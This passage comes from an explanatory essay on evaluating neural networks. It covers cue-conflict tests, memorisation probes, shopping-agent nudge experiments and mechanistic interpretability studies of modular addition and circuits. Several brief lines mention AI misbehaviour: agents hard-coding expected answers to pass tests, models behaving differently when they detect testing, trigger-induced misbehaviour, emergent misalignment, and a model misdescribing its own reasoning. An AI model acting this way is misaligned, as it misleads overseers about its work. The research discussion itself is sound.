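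Burgert and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the concern is justified. Smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that smoothing and shuffling were equally strong. The researchers also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges, which could confuse a network that didn't rely on shape at all. Comparisons within a column are therefore more reliable than those between columns. For example, both versions of ResNet-50 had the same architecture and received identical shuffled images, so the rise from 27.6% to 61.8% must come from how they were trained.

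The conflict test has further problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which textures the images contained. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, though the first network hardly recognises either cue.

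The scoring rule alone can change the result considerably. When Kim and colleagues let a range of networks choose from all their categories, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. When the choice was restricted to a smaller set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply that, of the answers that matched either shape or texture, 16% followed shape under the first rule and 40% under the second, for the same networks and images.

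Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that tests shape with categories people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and texture with categories like strawberries. Networks identify the cues far more often with this test, in 46% of cases for shape and 63% for texture. But clocks may be easier or harder to identify than strawberries for reasons unrelated to shape or texture, which would weaken the comparison.

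After seven years of argument, it's still reasonable to say that the older networks tended to follow texture when the two cues conflicted, but less reasonable to conclude that they ignored shape. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that a network restricted to patches 33 pixels wide could still include the correct label in its top five guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet images. This shows that small patches contain enough information to classify most photographs, but not that an unrestricted ResNet-50 uses only that information. Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 did badly when they shuffled tiles about 37 pixels wide.

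### Memory or a general procedure?

Researchers often want to know whether a language model's correct answer comes from a general procedure or from something similar in the training text. In an old puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. The wolf will eat the goat if he leaves them alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The seven-crossing solution appears in so many places that a model could easily have memorised it. Altered versions of the puzzle can help researchers tell whether the model is using a general procedure or relying on similar text.

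| Version | Answer from memory | Answer from working it out |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 7 | 7 |
| Different animals, same rules | 7, if the model recognises the puzzle | 7 |
| Boat holds the farmer and all three | 7 | 1 |

The version with the bigger boat distinguishes between the two hypotheses. It is easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain a failure. The version with different animals controls for wording. A model that fails both versions may be failing because the words are unfamiliar rather than because it is repeating the old solution.

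Most altered problems are not easier than the originals, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model gets 95% of the familiar problems right and 80% of the altered ones. One possibility is that it remembers the answers to a share r of the familiar problems and works out the rest with the same 80% success rate:

0.95 = r + (1 − r) × 0.80

This gives r = 0.75, so the model would be reciting three answers out of four. The two scores are equally consistent with the model reciting nothing and the altered problems being harder. A 15-point gap may therefore reflect a great deal of memorisation or none, and only evidence about the relative difficulty of the two sets can show which.

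The shift ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* made a good test because the unfamiliar shift of 2 was no harder than the familiar shift of 3. The experiment shows that whatever procedure GPT-4 had learned for a shift of 3 did not extend to a shift of 2. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised the messages, since the researchers had encoded the messages themselves.

Making problems longer is a less informative change. Cherep, Singh and Maes cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which language models' logical accuracy fell sharply as problems became more complex. A model that had memorised short examples would show this decline, but so would one that followed a sound procedure with a small chance of error at each step. If each step is right 98% of the time, the model solves 82% of ten-step problems, 36% of fifty-step problems and 13% of hundred-step problems. To separate these explanations,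 an experimenter would have to check whether accuracy per step stays the same as problems get longer, or compare familiar and unfamiliar problems of the same length.

Nonsense sentences can also test whether a model has learned a general rule or only familiar examples. Taylor and Taylor describe an experiment by Gulordava and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an older type of language model had learned grammar or only which words tend to occur together. They used grammatical but meaningless sentences, like Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The words in such a sentence rarely appear together, so knowing which words usually do doesn't help. The model still made reliable predictions about grammatical relations between distant words in four languages.

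Altered problems become less informative as models improve. Recent models make so few mistakes on simple tasks such as counting letters that their scores on familiar and unfamiliar versions can differ only slightly. Experimenters have to make the tasks harder first, as they did with o1. A published alteration can also end up in the training text of later models, and then it no longer tests how they handle unfamiliar problems. A good result on an old set of altered problems is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a general procedure.

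### What changes a shopping agent's choice?

Experiments on agents can vary the setting as well as the question. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built software that sits between an agent and a website and alters the pages before the agent reads them. They used it in a simulated online shop, where a language model received the text of two product pages in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

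The main experiment used 50 pairs of products, each pair from the same category and with similar prices and ratings. The researchers also wrote ten short messages, called nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each pair appeared with each message on the first product, on the second product, or on neither, making 1,500 set-ups. The researchers then chose new pairs with identical ratings, and later altered the pages so that the prices in those pairs were identical too.

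The table shows the effects for four of the models, in percentage points. An effect of 20 means an agent was 20 points more likely to choose a product with the feature than one without it.

| Feature | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 Nano | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 16.7 | −9.2 | 5.2 | 88.8 | 4.0 |
| Higher rating | 61.8 | 46.7 | 64.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Lower price | 24.5 | 32.5 | 30.2 | −0.9 | 9.4 |
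| Lower price, equal ratings | 75.5 | 20.4 | 93.2 | 1.3 | – |
| Originally cheaper, now equal prices and ratings | −9.0 | −10.2 | −4.6 | −0.3 | – |
| Nudge | 13.4 | 37.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Nudge, equal prices and ratings | 53.3 | 55.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 | – |

The row with equalised prices is a good control for other possible differences between cheap and expensive products, such as the length of their descriptions. When the researchers kept the same pairs and changed only the displayed prices, the agents no longer preferred the originally cheaper product, so price itself must have caused the preference. The cause of the larger price effect when ratings are equal is less clear, because the researchers also changed the pairs of products.

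Cherep, Ma and colleagues describe the agents as "strongly biased choosers". This description fits the effects of tab order better than the effects of ratings and price. The agents had no information about what the user wanted, and choosing the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products is a sensible default. The order of the tabs gives no information about the products. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it saw first, and most of the other models tended to choose the second when the ratings were equal.

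The researchers also gave six of the models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The stated preference then dominated the choice and largely suppressed the other effects. A statement that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of nudges that cited experts. So these models' sensitivity to ratings or prices in the main experiment depends on what they are told about the user, and an agent with better instructions might behave differently.

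The comparison with people also needs care. Thirty participants made 50 choices each, and only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on them. Every model was more sensitive than the participants on average across the features, but in the main experiment nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. The participants' purchases were also hypothetical, so they had little reason to study the ratings. The large effects on agents' choices are well established for these 2025 models, with two products and text-only pages, but how the agents compare with careful human shoppers is much less certain.

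### Different processes, same choices

Even a clean experiment may not reveal how an agent makes its choices. Cherep, Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents follow a hierarchy, looking at ratings first and using price only when the ratings are equal. That would explain why price matters so much more when ratings are equal. But an agent that gives 3 points for the higher rating and 2 points for the lower price, then picks the product with more points, would make the same choices. It would always pick the higher-rated product when the ratings differ, because 3 points outweigh 2, and the cheaper product when the ratings are equal.

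Researchers call this equifinality, where different processes lead to the same outcome. An experiment can sometimes tell the processes apart by using more informative inputs. If the points depended on the size of the difference, a huge saving could outweigh a slightly better rating, but under the hierarchy it never would. Cherep, Ma and colleagues varied the size of the differences and found that even a product at twice the price was chosen only modestly less often. This counts against a rule that weighs each saving by its size, but not against the rule with fixed points, which ignores size just as the hierarchy does.

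Comparing outputs cannot distinguish two processes that give the same output for every possible input, such as the two ways of computing the distance between two numbers. Behavioural experiments can therefore identify at best the function a system has learned, not the mechanism that computes it.

Response times can sometimes reveal more about how a system works. Taylor and Taylor studied an image classifier that can stop early when a picture is easy, and found that its response times fell into five distinct groups. From this they could infer, without looking inside the network, that it had exactly five intermediate points at which it could stop. This method works when different mechanisms take different amounts of time, but many mechanisms don't differ in this way.

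### When a failure doesn't show a missing ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do in a particular test. GPT-4.1 Nano's choices hardly depended on ratings, but it chose the first product so consistently that a preference for high ratings could barely have shown up. Its choices therefore aren't evidence that it can't tell which of two ratings is higher. To test whether it can, an experimenter would have to ask it about the ratings directly.

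Cherep, Singh and Maes draw a similar lesson from the study of animals, citing the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. Some animals looked unintelligent because they had been given unsuitable tests. A machine example is UNREAL, an agent that DeepMind researchers gave classic tests of human vision. It was slow to learn to point at the object on the left when the object on the right was larger. An earlier test had shown that it saw fine detail poorly, and the researchers had predicted from this that large objects would distract it, so its slowness need not mean that it had trouble learning about position. When they gave it a sharper view of the centre of the image, modelled on the human eye, its performance on other tasks improved.

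Success can also mislead. An agent that gets a program to pass every test may have fixed the bug or only hard-coded the expected answers. Researchers therefore have to rule out easier ways of passing before claiming that a system has an ability, and rule out unrelated obstacles before claiming that it lacks one, such as the unfamiliar style of the pictures in the line-drawing experiments. Language models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

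### How much do the untested inputs matter?

However well designed, an experiment covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of inputs of some kind. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

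(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 inputs. If a million people then use the system once each, up to about 1,000 failures would be consistent with the test.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Running 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 answers, but if failure depends mostly on the question, the effective number of trials is closer to 30, and the bound rises to about one in ten. The shopping experiment similarly reuses 50 pairs of products across its 1,500 set-ups, so its standard errors treat related trials as a group.

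The more serious restriction is that the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Three thousand training levels of CoinRun, all with the coin at the right-hand end, would not have shown what the agent did when the coin was elsewhere. If a particular phrase makes a model misbehave and occurs in one conversation in a million, 3,000 ordinary conversations have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Testing more ordinary conversations would raise that chance very slowly. An experimenter with a good hypothesis about the trigger could find it in one trial, which is why experimenters put so much effort into choosing inputs for which their hypotheses predict different outputs.

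### Combining experiments and changing the training data

Researchers can reduce these problems by combining experiments that have different weaknesses. If the results all support the same explanation, a rival explanation has to account for all of them. A network might fail on line drawings because they are unfamiliar, and it might classify a conflict image by texture because the texture covers the background. Neither flaw explains both results, so the two results together support the texture hypothesis better than either does alone.

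Running several experiments helps only if they don't share the same flaw. Ten studies that all use the 1,280 cue-conflict images would all have the problem that people can't agree on the textures. Experiments with different designs may also give conflicting results, as they did here. The conflicting results were still useful, because they forced researchers to separate two questions that the phrase "biased towards texture" had blurred: which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and how much accuracy it loses without each cue.

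A stronger reply is to change the training data and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Unlike psychologists, who can't raise the same person twice, researchers can train the same architecture twice on different data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every image in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When ResNet-50 was trained on these images and tested on the conflict images, 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched the shape, compared with 22% when it was trained on the original images.

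They included two controls. To make the training images, they used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the conflict images, so the network couldn't score well just by learning the quirks of one method. They also checked whether repainting the images had removed the local cues. A network restricted to patches nine pixels wide reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on normal ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. An unrestricted ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

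Taylor and Taylor conclude that the texture bias comes from regularities in ImageNet "rather than some principle innate" to the networks' design. The experiment shows that the architecture can learn to follow shape and that the training data affect which cue it follows. But normal ImageNet images contain both cues, so the data alone don't explain why training on them favoured texture. That also depends on the network's inductive bias, including the effects of the training recipe. Burgert and colleagues cite Hermann and colleagues, who found that texture bias depended more on the training objective and on how researchers altered the training images than on the architecture.

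The clearest example is a study of why image networks, like human eyes, are more precise for horizontal and vertical lines than for slanted ones. As Taylor and Taylor recount, Henderson and Serences suspected that the cause was the training photographs, which contain many horizontal and vertical edges. They first checked a network with random weights, to rule out that the architecture alone produced the bias. They then trained new networks on rotated photographs, and the orientations for which the networks were most precise rotated by the same amount. Their hypothesis was more specific than the general claim that training data matter, because it predicted what would change and by how much.

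The same method works for language models. Fine-tuning on insecure code with an educational framing showed that the code's apparent purpose affects emergent misalignment. No amount of questioning the original model could have established this. The inductive bias probe extends the method by fine-tuning a model on small new datasets to see how it extrapolates from them.

Changing the training data addresses a slightly different question from testing a finished model. A retrained ResNet-50 is a new network with its own learned function, so its behaviour is evidence about how training on certain data produces certain functions. Applying the result to the original network requires assuming that the same cause operated there. That assumption is safe when the behaviour follows the data as closely as it did in the rotation experiment, but less safe when a single new run merely behaves differently,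 since a new random seed can also change behaviour. If the budget allows, repeating the training with several seeds would settle whether the data caused the difference.

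## Does reading the network's internals supply the explanation?

Comparing outputs can at best identify the function a system has learned. To find the mechanism that computes it, researchers have to examine the trained network itself, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They have come closest to a full explanation with small networks that do modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

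### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and, after grokking, got nearly all of the others right. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it adds.

The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. The network first turns each number into a point on a circle, with 30° for each hour, and stores the point's cosine and sine. For 9 (at 270°) these are 0 and −1, and for 5 (at 150°) they are −0.87 and 0.5. It then adds the two angles with the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

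cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2π(9 + 5 − c)/12)

The score is 1 for c = 2, because 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, a full turn of the clock. It is 0.87 for the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

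The correct hour scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, which is a small gap, and on a 113-hour clock the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds the scores. At frequency k, each hour turns the hand by k × 30° instead of 30°, so neighbouring hours can be far apart. The table shows the scores at three frequencies.

| Hours from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 3 | Total |
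|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

With all three frequencies, no wrong answer scores above zero. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The researchers first noticed waves at these frequencies throughout the network, but waves could be present without affecting the answers, so they intervened to test whether they did. A formula with a single frequency described the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons well. When the researchers replaced each of those neurons' activity with the formula's value, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency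 did no harm. When they removed nearly everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

This evidence is unusually strong because Nanda and colleagues predicted both which parts the network needed and which it could do without, and both predictions held. But the improvement in the loss means that their formula describes a tidier function than the one the network computes, although the two give the same answers.

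They also never explained how the neurons produce the products of sines and cosines that the formula needs, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. A neuron in this network only adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, so it isn't obvious how a layer of them multiplies. The 2024 paper argues that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin slice of the area under a curve.

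Researchers have also begun to explain how training produces such a network. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. Which one comes to dominate depends on how strong each frequency is in the starting weights and how far its phases are out of alignment. This explanation addresses learning opacity as well as prediction opacity, though only for one task and a very small network.

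### The clock and the pizza

Adding angles requires multiplication. A transformer can multiply using attention, the part of the network that controls how much each position in the text draws on the others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add on a 59-hour clock, and in some of them fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. These networks still learned to add, but apparently by a different algorithm.

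Zhong and colleagues call the method of adding angles the Clock. In the method they call the Pizza, the network averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their average lies at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their average lies at 30°, on the edge. Both averages are on the same straight line through the centre, as are the averages of all other pairs that add up to 2. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the average. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

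Doubling the angle gives the same result for both ends of a line, since 2 × 210° and 2 × 30° both come to 60° on the circle. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, as in the small network that found the distance between two numbers. The resulting score is

score(c) = |cos(2π(a − b)/24)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/12)

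The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The first factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and zero for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the lines cross, so every answer gets a score of zero. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some nearly are, and the network handles them by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

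Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles. With one circle left, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right and failed where the Pizza formula predicted. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention got 100%. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

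The method a network used depended on its width and on how much of the ordinary attention the researchers kept. But these two methods covered only a minority of the networks. By the researchers' strict measure, 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks for later work.

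### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which we can identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify the hour. For example, 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and the only hour that does the same is 2 o'clock. A wave with k = 4 repeats every three hours and a wave with k = 3 repeats every four, so neurons with those frequencies could pick out the two remainders.

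This doesn't work exactly for 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its own circle, and that the answer is the number where the groups overlap. Their theory predicts that a network can solve the task with a number of frequencies that grows only as the logarithm of the clock's size. The Clock, Pizza and other networks they trained matched this prediction.

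Some of the same researchers later went further, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They examined whole groups of neurons that shared a frequency. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc as in a Pizza. Over hundreds of training runs, networks with fixed and ordinary attention had nearly the same pattern.

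This disagreement is partly about how much detail belongs in an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can carry out the same search but store their lists differently. If such differences are ignored, the Clock and the Pizza may well be the same algorithm. But the two sides also disagree about the facts. Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the two numbers affected the right answer's score in Pizza networks but not in Clock networks, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that it affected the neurons in both. These findings may be compatible, because Zhong and colleagues looked at the final scores and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at an earlier stage.

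A network trained on modular addition should be among the easiest to explain from its internals, because it is tiny, people understand the task perfectly, and a computer can check every possible input in moments. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, even though they agree about every output.

### Attribution graphs

In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic dealt with this in 2025 by building a more readable substitute for part of the model. They described the method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

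The researchers first trained a second network to imitate the outputs of Claude's neuron layers. Its units, called features, far outnumber Claude's neurons, but only a few are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "rabbit". For a single prompt, the researchers then replace the neurons with the features, keep the attention as it was in the original model, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With the attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a sum of weighted connections, which a computer can calculate exactly. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows between them. The researchers remove the weak arrows, then group and name the features by hand.

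The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it on that model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude appeared to activate features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not, on its own, explain that change.

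The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples showed a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs also leave part of the model unexplained by design. The method takes the attention from the original run, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, and the error terms have no interpretation.

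Still, the graphs have revealed things that the model's own explanations did not. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude combines a rough total with an exact last digit. If the rough total is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the graph gives no sign that Claude used it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. A model's account of its own reasoning therefore needs checking against other evidence.

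### Networks that are easier to read

OpenAI's researchers tried to make the original network readable, so they wouldn't need a substitute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it easier to trace what affects it.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance on the task. In what was left, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs a matching mark. This small circuit does the task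 on its own, and deleting it makes the model fail.

This is a much more complete account than an attribution graph gives, but it covers a simple behaviour in a sparse model that OpenAI built to be easy to study. The researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. An explanation of a sparse model also may not hold for an ordinary model with the same loss.

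Some work from 2026 suggests that ordinary neurons may be more readable than researchers had assumed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a study in which Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate steps of questions about cities, states and capitals. They could change the answers by adjusting these neurons. In another example that year, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

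These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer, but the explanation built around those neurons may not be the only one that fits.

### 45,543 explanations of a six-neuron network

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence a method allows fits only that explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to list the candidates. The first network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

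A network with four neurons shows how such a simple function can have several explanations. As before, each neuron passes on its total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first two neurons compute a − b and b − a. The other two compute a + b and a + b − 1. The output is half the sum of the first pair, plus half the third neuron, minus the fourth. We count any output above 0.25 as "yes".

| Inputs a, b | Contribution of first pair | Contribution of second pair | Output |
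|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair alone is a circuit that gives every correct answer, and it can be described as "a without b, or b without a". The second pair alone also gives every correct answer, but it is in a different place and uses a different algorithm, which can be described as "at least one of a and b, but not both".

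Méloux and colleagues searched their network in two ways. First, they tested every possible circuit to see whether it computed XOR by itself, and then looked for logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the activity of its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could be carrying out each step. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking that the outputs still agreed. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

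As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

The total of 45,543 probably overstates how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by one connection that hardly matters, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But Méloux and colleagues also found truly different algorithms that passed the same tests, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

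They found fewer explanations when they trained one network to compute several functions at once, though going beyond four functions did not noticeably reduce the number further. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks with the same weights. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Yavuz also cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour.

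### Two analysts, one network

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether different analysts would arrive at similar ones. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and a well-studied task. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Users of circuit-finding software must choose, for example, how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and planned 18,480 combinations. One option failed to run, which left 15,840. Just under half of these, 7,561, produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

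Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in the late layers. Standardising the measure of damage, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

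Some of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. That is lower than the 38.2% for random circuits, but two analysts would still blame different layers in more than a quarter of cases.

Mahale tested whether these circuits were different views of one mechanism by checking whether two circuits got the same examples right. They did so hardly more often than they would by chance, so the circuits were not interchangeable. But many of the circuits were poor. A third had only 10 connections, and the smallest got about half the examples right. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit like that, even if the software's settings allowed it. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed with others of the same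 size, but a circuit with 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections does little to simplify the model.

Mahale's practical concern is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's "general logic". A circuit is weak evidence for such a document if a second analyst using the same software would have filed a contradictory document. The study covers one small model and one task, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller elsewhere. For now, it is a good reason to ask for results under several settings before relying on a circuit.

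### How much of a neuron group matters?

Yavuz examined what an experiment like Goodfire's can establish, using different neurons and models. The study selected 12 neurons at a time in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

In the first experiment, a small Qwen model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like a circuit for capitals.

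Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, and the answer didn't change. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the question was. The model needed this steady signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about, say, Paris. Comparing the neurons with random ones could not have revealed this, because that comparison shows only that they matter more than most neurons.

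The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases, the model then began its answer with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". It never did so with random neurons. The same 12 neurons had a much weaker effect on questions about other subjects.

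Changing a model's preferred answer rarely required changing all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 cases where changing the whole group changed the answer, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model had been less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less confident answers after looking at some of the results.

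Different subsets of neurons can each change the answer without being rival explanations. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and changing any one of 12 neurons takes away 1 point. Changing any four neurons is then enough to change the answer, which gives 495 different minimal subsets. All of them are covered by the fact that changing each neuron takes away a point. Yavuz found that adding up the effects of single neurons, with some scaling, predicted the effects of subsets quite well. So a description of what every neuron contributes might be unique, even though the statement "these four neurons produce the answer" isn't.

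### Is it enough to predict and intervene?

Méloux and colleagues consider a reply to the whole problem: an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict what a network will do and change it in the way they intend. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, and they don't consider this a problem.

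For many purposes, this seems right. An engineer who wants to stop a model from using a particular cue needs an intervention that works, and may not care whether another would also work. But the reply depends on how accurate the predictions are, and a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour on the tested inputs can fail on others.

In the four-neuron network, for example, the two pairs of neurons agree on all four inputs in the table. On the new input a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the first pair contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.5, so the whole network outputs "yes", but the explanation based on the first pair predicts "no".

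We learn more by intervening on the network. If we disable the neuron that computes a − b, the explanation based on the first pair predicts that the network will now output "no" for the input (1, 0). It still outputs "yes", because the second pair contributes 0.5. If we disable the neuron that computes a + b instead, the explanation based on the second pair fails in the same way. Only an explanation that includes both pairs correctly predicts all of these results.

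If an explanation must predict behaviour on new inputs and under interventions that its supporters did not choose, many of the competing explanations will fail. Two that pass every such test may differ only in ways that don't matter for using the network. The practical standard is therefore a good one if people apply it strictly, but most of the circuits in these studies had to pass much easier tests.

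### Can an explanation be complete?

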